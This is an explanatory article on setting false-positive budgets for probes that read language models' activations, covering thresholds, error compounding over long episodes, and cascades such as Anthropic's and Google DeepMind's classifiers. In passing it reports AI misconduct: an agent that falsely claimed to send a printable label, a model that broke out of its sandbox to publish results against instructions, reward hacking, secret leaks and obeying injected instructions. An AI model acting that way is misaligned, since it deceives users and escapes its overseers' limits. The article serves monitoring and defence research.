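# False-positive budgets for monitors that read a model's internal state over long deployments

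## What an internal monitor reads and what a false-positive budget is

A large language model such as Claude or Gemini answers questions, writes code and, when a developer gives it tools, works as an agent that sends emails or edits files on its own. The companies that run these models want to know when a user is trying to get something dangerous out of one, or when the model itself is doing something its user would not approve of. They can attach small classifiers to the model's internal computations and raise an alarm when the output indicates a problem. These classifiers use little enough computation to run continuously on every request. But on a service that handles millions of requests, almost all of them harmless, even a very low error rate produces false alarms steadily. A false-positive budget is the number of false alarms the operator can handle in a given time.

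False-positive budgets are already a practical concern. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind classifiers that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini against people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of its own classifiers on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some published work on staying within a false-positive budget adds a second, more accurate check after a classifier that uses little compute. Other work seeks a statistical guarantee on false alarms over a whole run of the model, or starts from the fact that real misbehaviour is rare, so most alarms can be false even when the classifier is good.

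### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the token's activation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the open model Gemma 3 27B has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers at each, or almost 190,000 numbers per token. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch* that single values rarely correspond to a concept a person would recognise, so nobody can find "is lying" by looking up one position in the list.

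The pattern across the numbers can still be informative, and a probe is a small classifier that developers train to pick it up. The simplest sort, a linear probe, multiplies each number x in the activation by a learned weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a function known as the sigmoid:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

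For example, an activation might consist of only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −2. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 2, −0.5 and −1. Adding these to the constant gives −1.5, which the sigmoid converts to a score of about 0.18. A large positive total would give a score near 1.

To find the probe's weights, developers label a set of texts as bad or benign, run them through the model, save the activations, and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. This doesn't change the model. The labels usually apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and the opening of a harmful answer may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful more heavily in training, so that it can still give a harmless opening a low score. Designs also differ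 in how many layers they use. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers, and found that their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer.

Developers train probes to detect quite different things. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) lists misuse, deception and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read). *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) covers reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task. Its probes could often flag the behaviour while the model was still generating, before any text reached a user.

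Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a probe has no access to information that the text does not contain. The model computes its activations from the text it is given, so if the model is fixed and the computation is deterministic, anyone with all of that text and unlimited skill at analysing it could predict the model's behaviour at least as well as a probe can. A probe's advantage is practical, because the model has already done the analysis and the useful part may be easy to extract.

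That is also why probes need so little computation. The activations exist anyway, and the probe adds roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. For the Gemma example, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion to pass the same token through a separate small language model, a ratio of about 1 to 20,000. Gao timed the extraction step on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that capturing one layer added no measurable delay with one request at a time and 0.067% with eight at once. The overhead grows when an operator wants very many probes or reads many layers, and Spanioli and David set out to reduce it. With a thousand of their stripped-down classifiers running together, the model kept 97–98% of its normal throughput.

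### From token scores to an alarm

An episode is one run of the model from first input to last output, whether a conversation or an agent's task, and its trajectory is the record of its steps. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) describes an episode in which a user asks an agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user that the attachment was unreadable. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

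Suppose a monitor for false reports is running on the second agent. The probe scores each token that the agent writes. Most of the scores might sit around 0.05 and then climb to 0.9 in the closing report. Next comes aggregation, the rule that turns many token scores into one score for the episode: Zhang and colleagues take the highest token score, while other rules average the scores or smooth out lone spikes. With the highest score as the rule, this episode gets 0.9. The operator has chosen a threshold beforehand, say 0.8, with the help of a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Since 0.9 is above 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm. The word "monitor" covers all of this machinery, the probe together with its aggregation rule and its threshold. (The scores here are invented. Zhang and colleagues applied their probes afterwards, to an open model that replayed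 the transcripts, so the activations were not those of the agents that had written them.)

The operator decides how the system responds to a flag. The harshest response is to block, and in the streaming system of Cunningham and colleagues a single flag cuts off the rest of the output. A gentler response is to escalate the case to a classifier that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade. In their trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The third option is to ask a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long agent session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI does not say that this monitor uses activations, but the response would be the same if it did.

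The operator also has to decide whether to count alarms per token, query, episode or user task. The choice changes every number that follows, because a unit with more chances to cross the threshold crosses it more often. Gao argues for counting by task or trajectory, since people bear the burden of an alarm at that level. One of Gao's experiments counts ten attempts at the same task as one unit, because some systems retry. Some published results mix units. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn but detections per trajectory, and their trajectories average 16 turns, so more than 1% of honest episodes could set off an alarm at their 1% false-positive rate.

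### Counting the errors

Imagine that a monitor has scored 10,000 episodes and somebody has since established which were really bad.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign episodes | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign units that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of bad units that it flags, here 80%. The base rate is the share of all units that are bad, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. This monitor classifies 99% of benign episodes correctly, but more than half of its alarms are false because benign episodes far outnumber bad ones.

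Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 misses but also flag more of the 9,900. Raising it would do the reverse. Small changes in the false-positive rate can greatly change how much a monitor catches. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect outright false claims caught 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%) when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless turns, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few trajectories, the exact percentages are unreliable, but an operator whose false-positive budget allowed only the 1% setting would have missed 30 of the 37.

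The same probe has a high AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Because it doesn't refer to any threshold, it is a poor guide to a monitor with a tight false-positive budget. Suppose 2% of benign episodes score higher than every bad episode, and the other 98% score lower than every bad episode. The AUROC is then 0.98, but any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of benign episodes catches no bad episodes.

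A monitor's AUROC can fall while its detection rate at a chosen false-positive budget rises. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, to optimize its ranking only at false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this result as exploratory because it came after looking at the test results. A version tuned for 5% did worse than the original monitor.

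### What the budget buys and who pays

With the episode as the alarm unit, the budget is a multiplication:

false alarms per day = episodes per day × false-positive rate

The expected number of false alarms is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of benign episodes, though using all episodes makes little difference when bad ones are rare. A service with a million episodes a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. To set a threshold, an operator would work backwards from the number of false alarms the staff can handle. If they can handle 200 a day, the false-positive rate must not exceed 0.02%.

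Blocked users are the most visible harm from false positives. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its viability. That is 3,800 refusals per million queries, compared with 500 for the newer system, which refuses 0.05%. Both figures include any refusals that were deserved. Kramár and colleagues treat false alarms on ordinary traffic as much worse than false alarms on legitimate security questions that look like attacks. When they choose a threshold, they give the former a weight of 50 and the latter a weight of 2, with missed attacks weighted at 5.

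Escalation sends a flagged query to a second classifier instead of refusing it immediately. At a rate of 5.5%, 55,000 of every million queries are escalated, which would be intolerable as a refusal rate but is a manageable amount of extra computation. Human review time is the scarcest resource. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 1,000 false alarms a day take about 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. A false alarm in a long agent session also stops the work until someone checks it. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

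Gao describes two ways to choose a threshold. An operator can set the highest tolerable false-positive rate and pick the threshold that catches the most within that limit. Or the operator can assign a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, then pick the threshold with the best balance after subtracting the cost of running the monitor. The second method is better in principle, but it needs those values, and Gao did not measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions. An operator who lacks them can still use a fixed limit on the false-positive rate.

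### Two ways for misalignment to arrive late

A model is misaligned, roughly, when it pursues something its developers and users did not want. Late-arising misalignment is bad behaviour that is absent at the start and appears later. "Later" has two meanings, which place different requirements on a monitor.

Misbehavior can come late in an episode. OpenAI tested a model built to work alone for very long periods and had to pause access after it misbehaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not caught. In one run, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public GitHub repository, as the benchmark's instructions had asked. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A monitor for this kind of failure has to process hours of harmless tokens without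 a false alarm and still flag the misbehavior when it happens.

It can also mean late in a deployment, and the bad episode may then be short and bad from its first token. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a model with largely benign motives at launch could acquire dangerous ones in use. A rare misaligned instance might pass its goals on through shared code, memory files or the internet. A crude version of this happened when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler for a period. Redwood thinks serious versions are still quite unlikely with current models and expects the risk to grow.

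Models that keep learning after release could change without any such contagion. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then, over six months of ordinary use, picks up knowledge of exploits that the tests never measured. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats that number as an order of magnitude at best. Developers would have trained the monitor's probe and chosen its threshold before such a change, so both the detection rate and the false-positive rate may have moved since.

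## How small error rates add up over tokens, episodes and days

A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses its threshold has a new chance to be wrong at every token. Call each of these chances a look. Suppose that in a harmless episode each look produces a false alarm with probability p, so it stays quiet with probability 1 − p. If the looks are independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help to predict another, then all n of them stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is the remainder:

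1 − (1 − p)^n

Gao calculates the chance of at least one false alarm when each look has a 5% false-alarm rate. It is 22.6% after five looks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty.

If the looks aren't independent, p and n only give a range for the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode. The chance is at least p, because a false alarm at the first look is enough. It is at most np (or 1, if np is more than 1), because adding the n separate chances counts an episode with two false alarms twice. It equals p when the looks in an episode all raise false alarms together or not at all, and np when no episode has more than one false alarm.

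| Looks at p = 5% | Alarms always coincide | Looks are independent | Alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

Testing the monitor on more separate tokens would estimate p more precisely but would not narrow this range, as Gao points out. The developer has to count false alarms on whole episodes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that warn when a model is about to fall into a repetitive loop. The probes score every token, but the paper chooses the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of healthy responses, such as 5%, triggers an alarm at any token. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe output triggers an alarm at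 any step.

### A service with 10 million episodes a day

A hypothetical service handles 10 million episodes a day, each 20,000 tokens long, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.05% per episode. Almost all the episodes are benign, so the monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms a day, or 1.8 million a year.

The average of 5,000 false alarms a day doesn't depend on whether episodes are independent, because expected counts add up either way, but the variation from day to day does. If the episodes were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000), and nearly every day would bring between 4,800 and 5,200 false alarms. But real traffic includes many similar episodes. If one customer runs an automated job that produces 2,000 nearly identical episodes overnight, a false alarm on one of them probably means a false alarm on most of them.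 An operator with just enough reviewers for the average would fall behind on days when that happens.

At the same rate, someone who starts ten episodes a day for a year would have about an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors across those 3,650 episodes were independent. In practice, a person's episodes resemble one another, so false alarms probably fall repeatedly on some users, such as security researchers, and rarely on others.

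To find out how strict the monitor must be at each token, the operator works backwards from 0.05%. If all 20,000 tokens were independent looks, the per-token rate p would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^20,000 = 0.0005

which gives p ≈ 0.0005 / 20,000, or 2.5 in 100 million. Because np is so small here, the independent case almost reaches the upper limit of the range. Assuming independence is therefore cautious: dependence between tokens can hardly make the episode's false-positive rate any worse, and may make it much better.

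If the probe's pre-sigmoid scores on benign tokens follow a Gaussian distribution, a false-positive rate of 2.5 in 100 million per token requires a threshold 5.45 standard deviations above the benign mean. If the tokens are so strongly correlated that an episode amounts to only 1,250 independent checks, a threshold of 4.94 standard deviations gives the same false-positive rate per episode. With a single check per episode, the threshold would be 3.29 standard deviations.

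| Independent looks per episode | Allowed false-alarm rate per look | Threshold, in standard deviations above the benign average |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5 in 100 million | 5.45 |
| 1,250 | 4 in 10 million | 4.94 |
| 1 | 5 in 10,000 | 3.29 |

Raising the threshold makes the monitor miss more misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves for one token, and the scores of such tokens average 5 standard deviations above the benign mean, with the same spread. The monitor would catch the token about 96% of the time with the threshold at 3.29, 52% at 4.94 and 33% at 5.45. Misbehaviour that lasts for many tokens gives the monitor more chances to catch it, so the monitor could miss less in practice.

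Longer episodes need only slightly higher thresholds if the scores are Gaussian. A tenfold increase in length, to 200,000 independent tokens per episode, raises the threshold from 5.45 to 5.85. But the size of the increase depends on the shape of the distribution's far end, where developers have the least data. If the chance of exceeding a score fell with the fourth power of the score, the same tenfold increase in length would require a threshold 1.78 times as high. Leaving the threshold unchanged would raise the false-positive rate roughly tenfold, to about 0.5%, and the service would have about 50,000 false alarms a day.

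### How many independent looks an episode contains

Tokens in the same episode are not independent, since a conversation about chemistry is likely to stay on chemistry for a while. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the correlation between a model's activations at two positions in a text, averaged over many texts, as the distance between the positions increased. In the open model Gemma 2 9B, the correlation faded with distance, but more slowly in the deeper layers. They attribute this to features that stay active over long stretches of text, and the correlations shrank when they removed those features from the activations. However, their measure covers the whole activation, while a probe uses only one weighted combination of its numbers. Probe scores are likely to be correlated too, but an operator can't infer from these results how strongly.

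The effective number of looks expresses the correlation as a count. It is the number of independent looks that would produce the episode-level false-positive rate A that the monitor really has, given its rate p per look:

effective looks = ln(1 − A) / ln(1 − p)

Geneticists use the same formula when they test many neighbouring sites on a genome, which are also correlated. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) cautions that the effective number of tests depends on the threshold. It also finds no mathematical proof for the common practice of estimating that number from correlations and then using it to set the threshold. An operator who did this could exceed the false-positive budget without knowing it.

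In an experiment in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share, and a second agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Each time the first agent is about to write a message or use a tool, a probe scores its activations, so a look here is one such call to the model. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret. The episodes in which the agent was asked and always refused had a median of 23 calls. If flags were independent across calls, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one, but the probe flagged 59% (30 of 51). By the formula, 23 calls were therefore equivalent to about 17 independent looks, though this estimate is rough because the episodes varied in length.

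The gap arises because flags cluster. The 30 flagged episodes had 77 flags, or about 2.6 each. But in the 19 test episodes where nobody asked for the secret, the probe raised 16 flags in 12 episodes, so they hardly clustered. The samples are small, but they suggest that the effective number of looks can differ between kinds of harmless traffic even with the same probe and threshold.

Clustering didn't help Raghav much. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 2 of 51 refusing episodes, the probe caught 10 of the 38 episodes in which the agent leaked the secret, down from 33. Raghav chose this threshold using the test episodes themselves, to illustrate the trade-off, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

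In extreme value theory, the ratio of effective looks to actual looks at very high thresholds is called the extremal index, θ. The highest of n correlated scores then behaves like the highest of nθ independent ones. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Some variations on the extremal index* that 1/θ can be understood as the average number of threshold crossings in a cluster. One of their examples replaces each value in a random series with the highest of three consecutive values, so a single extreme value typically appears three times in a row and θ is 1/3. The hypothetical service has 1,250 effective looks out of 20,000, so θ is 1/16 and false crossings would come in clusters averaging 16 tokens.

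An operator can estimate θ from recorded scores. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) describes a method that puts two crossings in the same cluster if fewer than a chosen number of observations separate them. The estimate is 1 divided by the average cluster size.

But clusters can shrink as the threshold rises. Buriticá and colleagues note that θ equals 1 for Gaussian scores as long as their correlation fades with distance faster than 1 divided by the logarithm of the distance, which is a weak requirement. At high enough thresholds, such scores cross one at a time, and correlation no longer reduces the effective number of looks. Scores with heavier tails can still cross in clusters. Suppose each score is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. If the noise is Gaussian, θ is 1, but if it follows a heavier-tailed distribution (Student's t with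 four degrees of freedom), their formula for the size of the scores, ignoring sign, gives a θ of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which means clusters of about three.

That makes the middle row of the service's table (threshold 4.94) the least reliable. It assumes both Gaussian scores and clusters of 16, and those assumptions conflict in the limit of very high thresholds. The row is still possible, because strongly correlated Gaussian scores can cluster at thresholds people would use. But an operator who measures clusters at a loose threshold can't assume they will be as large at a strict one. Counting false alarms on whole episodes at the intended threshold avoids the problem, but it takes many benign episodes, since at a rate of 0.05% only one in 2,000 gives a false alarm.

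### Chance fluctuations and benign content that resembles the target

A false alarm can have two causes. Some benign tokens score high by accident, because an odd phrase or unusual formatting pushes the activation in the direction the probe measures. The computation may be deterministic, but these fluctuations are unrelated to the property the probe is supposed to detect, and they differ from one passage to the next. Other benign tokens score high because the text resembles what the probe learned to find. For example, a student's question about how a computer virus spreads has a lot in common with an attacker's.

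Averaging more scores can reduce false positives caused by random fluctuation. If an episode contains k effectively independent scores, their average has 1/√k the standard deviation of a single score. If the threshold is half a standard deviation above the benign average, a single Gaussian score exceeds it by chance 31% of the time. The average of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same threshold is 5 standard deviations away, and the average exceeds it by chance about 3 times in 10 million.

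Averaging doesn't help with the second cause, because the scores are high for a reason that persists. For example, Raghav's probe was tested on new episodes in which the operator allowed the agent to share the secret. When the agent shared it immediately after reading the file that contained it, the probe's score crossed the threshold in 35 of 36 cases if the other agent had asked at once, and in 91 of 91 if it had asked later. The score also crossed the threshold in 45 of 46 forbidden leaks right after a read. At other moments the probe distinguished somewhat between the two, flagging 61% of forbidden leaks and 33% of permitted disclosures when the other agent asked at once. Raghav concludes that the probe mostly detects a coming disclosure, whether or not the rules allow it. Scoring more tokens would make that detection more certain but wouldn't show whether the disclosure was allowed.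 Raghav proposes teaching a detector the difference by training it on episodes where sharing is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden.

The two causes also behave differently as episodes get longer. Suppose that of the hypothetical service's 5,000 daily false alarms, 3,000 come from chance fluctuations, 1,000 from short benign passages that resemble the target, and 1,000 from episodes whose whole subject resembles it. Now suppose episodes become ten times as long, while their number and the threshold stay the same and a single high score still raises an alarm.

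| Cause of the false alarm | Per day at 20,000 tokens | Per day at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance fluctuation | 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| Short benign passage that resembles the target | 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Whole subject resembles the target | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | about 41,000 |

Longer episodes are more likely to raise false alarms from chance fluctuations because they contain more tokens. False alarms from passages that resemble what the monitor is meant to detect also increase, if a longer episode is more likely to contain such a passage. When the resemblance comes from the episode's subject, extra length doesn't increase the number of episodes with false alarms, because those episodes were already raising alarms at the shorter length.

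If the monitor instead averaged the scores over each episode, chance fluctuations would nearly vanish in the longer episodes. A benign passage of 50 high-scoring tokens would also matter less, because it is a small fraction of 200,000, but 50 tokens of real misbehaviour would lose just as much influence. The 1,000 daily false alarms from lookalike subjects would remain, and the operator could reduce them only by raising the threshold further, training a better probe or checking the cases with other information.

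### More probes and more attempts

An operator who wants to detect deception, cyberattacks and prompt injection may run a separate probe for each, and the false alarms from all of them count toward the same budget. Ten probes with a false-positive rate of 0.05% each could together flag up to 0.5% of benign episodes, or 50,000 a day on the hypothetical service. If their errors were independent, the total would be about 49,900. Probes that use the same activations may well make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the number of benign episodes flagged.

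To keep the total at 0.05%, the operator can give each of the ten probes a limit of 0.005%. Statisticians call this equal division the Bonferroni correction, and it works whether or not the probes' errors are related. The operator can also divide the total unequally, for example by giving 0.03% to the probe for the most serious danger and 0.02% to the other nine combined. With equal shares and independent Gaussian tokens, each probe's threshold rises from 5.45 to 5.85 standard deviations, the same increase that an episode ten times as long would require.

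When many classifiers run at once, their combined false positives can matter more than the compute they use. Spanioli and David ran a thousand small classifiers at once and barely slowed their model. But on the hypothetical service, a thousand independent classifiers, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per episode, would together flag 39% of benign episodes, or 3.9 million a day.

Retries have a similar effect. If an agent makes up to ten attempts at a task and the operator counts alarms by task, a false-positive rate of 0.05% per attempt becomes up to 0.5% per task. The attempts share the same instructions and often the same files, so their false alarms are probably more likely to occur together than those of ten unrelated episodes. A system that stops at the first alarm makes fewer attempts, so the operator would have to measure its false-positive rate separately.

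Gao tested how retries affect detection, using monitors that predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker, which it had just read. For each number of attempts, Gao reset the threshold so that no more than 5% of cases should have a false alarm on any safe attempt. A monitor that used the visible text caught 5 of the 14 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker when each case had one attempt. It caught 6 of 31 with three attempts, 3 of 33 with five, and 2 of 38 with ten. A monitor that also used activations caught 2 of 14 with one attempt and 1 of 38 with ten. Extra attempts gave both monitors more chances to catch an unsafe action, but the stricter thresholds outweighed this benefit. Gao warns that this is not a clean comparison, because changing the number of attempts also changed which cases counted as unsafe.

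## The case for a cheap probe backed by a second check

The hypothetical service needs such strict thresholds because every crossing raises an alarm. In a cascade, a second classifier, usually another language model that reads the text, checks each crossing before it affects anyone, so the operator can set the probe's threshold low enough to miss very little.

Probes need a second check because they often do badly at strict thresholds. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, those where the model's output could have serious consequences. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they used as a classifier detected 55%. Neither figure is good enough for a monitor whose false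 alarms affect users. The probes detected far more at false-positive rates of 20–40%, which an operator can tolerate if a flag only triggers further analysis.

Some of the probe's errors also look easy to correct. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". A language model that reads the whole question would probably classify it correctly.

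### The combined false-positive rate

Suppose a cascade raises an alarm only when the probe flags an episode and the classifier then flags it too. Its false-positive rate is a product:

combined false-positive rate = a × b′

Here, a is the share of benign episodes that the probe flags, and b′ is the share of those flagged episodes that the classifier also flags. If the probe flags 5% and the classifier flags 1% of what it receives, the combined rate is 0.05%. With 10 million episodes a day, the hypothetical service would send about 500,000 to the classifier and have about 5,000 false alarms. The budget is the same as before, but the probe can now flag one benign episode in 20 instead of one in 2,000.

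Detection rates multiply too. If the probe flags 95% of bad episodes and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The classifier only checks what the probe flags, so the probe needs a low threshold. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, express the gain as a likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The probe's ratio is 19 and the classifier's is 90, so the cascade's is 19 × 90, or 1,710.

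The weak point is b′. An operator who tests the classifier on general benign traffic measures a different number, b, its false-positive rate on all benign episodes. The two are equal only if the probe's errors and the classifier's errors are independent. If φ is the correlation between their flags on benign episodes, the share that both flag is

ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a = 5% and b = 1%, small correlations matter a great deal:

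| Correlation φ | Classifier's false-positive rate on what it receives (b′) | Combined rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 0.27% | 27,000 |
| 0.44 (the maximum here) | 20% | 1% | 100,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, usually considered weak, multiplies the false alarms by more than five. At the maximum correlation, the probe flags every benign episode that the classifier gets wrong, so the cascade has as many false alarms as the classifier would alone and saves only computation. Noumi and colleagues likewise find that a cascade collapses to a single stage once the errors of its two scorers correlate.

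How strongly the two checks' false alarms are correlated depends on what causes them. Chance fluctuations in the activations are unlikely to trigger a false alarm in a separate model that reads the text, but benign content that resembles the target can trigger one in both. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that look like attacks. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security questions.

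Suppose 1% of benign traffic consists of such security questions, and the two classifiers make independent errors within each kind of traffic. A cascade that required both flags would wrongly flag about 0.012% of benign prompts, and about 80% of those would be security questions. Multiplying the two overall false-positive rates would give an estimate of only 0.003%.

A classifier that works from a written prompt adds another uncertainty. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which covers language models that check the findings of security-scanning software, reports that the model's decisions depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on how much material it gets at once, which makes the standard theory of combined classifiers hard to apply. An operator is safer measuring b′ directly, on benign cases that the probe has escalated.

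### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic's system of January 2026 is the best public evidence that a cascade can run within a tight budget. It screens for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. Cunningham and colleagues measured its 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real requests but its verdicts had no effect. It would have refused roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

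The 0.05% counts true and false flags together, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Precision is unknown because nobody has published how many of the refused requests were real attempts to get weapons information.

The classifier does not simply overrule the probe. For an escalated exchange, the system combines their logits, which are the totals before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

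Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe's logit is 1 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −1.25 and the system allows the exchange. If the probe's logit rises to 4 and the classifier's stays at −4, the final score is 0.4 and the system refuses. A high probe score can therefore cause a refusal even when the classifier's score is well below 0. The product formula still holds, but b′ has to be the share of escalated benign exchanges that the combined score flags.

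Averaging helps most when the two scores are wrong on different cases. If their errors have the same standard deviation and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies that standard deviation by √((1 + ρ)/2). That factor is 0.71 when ρ = 0 but 0.95 when ρ = 0.8, which is hardly an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less computation.

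However, these correlations come from attempted attacks, so they show only that the probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks. The false-positive budget depends on whether the two raise false alarms on different benign requests. The paper offers only a hint about this, which is that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

The history of the system makes it clearer what the cascade contributed. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

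| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

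Most of the drop in refusal rate, from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers to 0.05%, came before the move to cascades. Anthropic's later version of the older design, with no cascade, already refused only 0.073%. Moving from one large classifier to a cascade left the refusal rate almost unchanged, and the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The compute required, however, fell dramatically. The vulnerability rates also improved, but the last one rests on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts and the second on two in 226,000, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The designs also protected different Claude models.

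The saving in computation follows from the escalation rates. In the cascade without a probe, a classifier about a third the size of the larger one read everything and escalated about 10% of traffic. Per exchange, that cascade used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as the larger classifier. A probe adds almost no computation, so at 5.5% escalation the new system uses about 0.055 times as much as the larger classifier. This is about an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, which matches the published figure.

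The earlier cascade also shows how to set the first stage's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the resulting escalations. They controlled false alarms at the larger classifier, setting its threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset when used alone.

### Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini

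The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for cyberattack requests has two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt at or below the lower threshold passes. A prompt at or above the upper threshold gets a flag immediately, with no further check. Only prompts between the two go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides. The false-positive rate is therefore a sum:

combined false-positive rate = h + m × b′

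where h is the share of benign prompts above the upper threshold, m is the share between the thresholds, and b′ is the share of those that Flash wrongly flags. For example, with h = 0.02%, m = 8% and b′ = 0.5%, the total is 0.06%. A better language model could reduce the 0.04% that comes from the middle but not the 0.02% that comes from the probe alone. So the claim that a second check sees every false alarm before a user does is not true of this design, and the upper threshold has to meet a strict limit by itself.

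The design makes sense if the language model is also fallible. Kramár and colleagues found that sending more prompts to Flash lowered the error at first but then raised it, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The setting with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of the inference cost.

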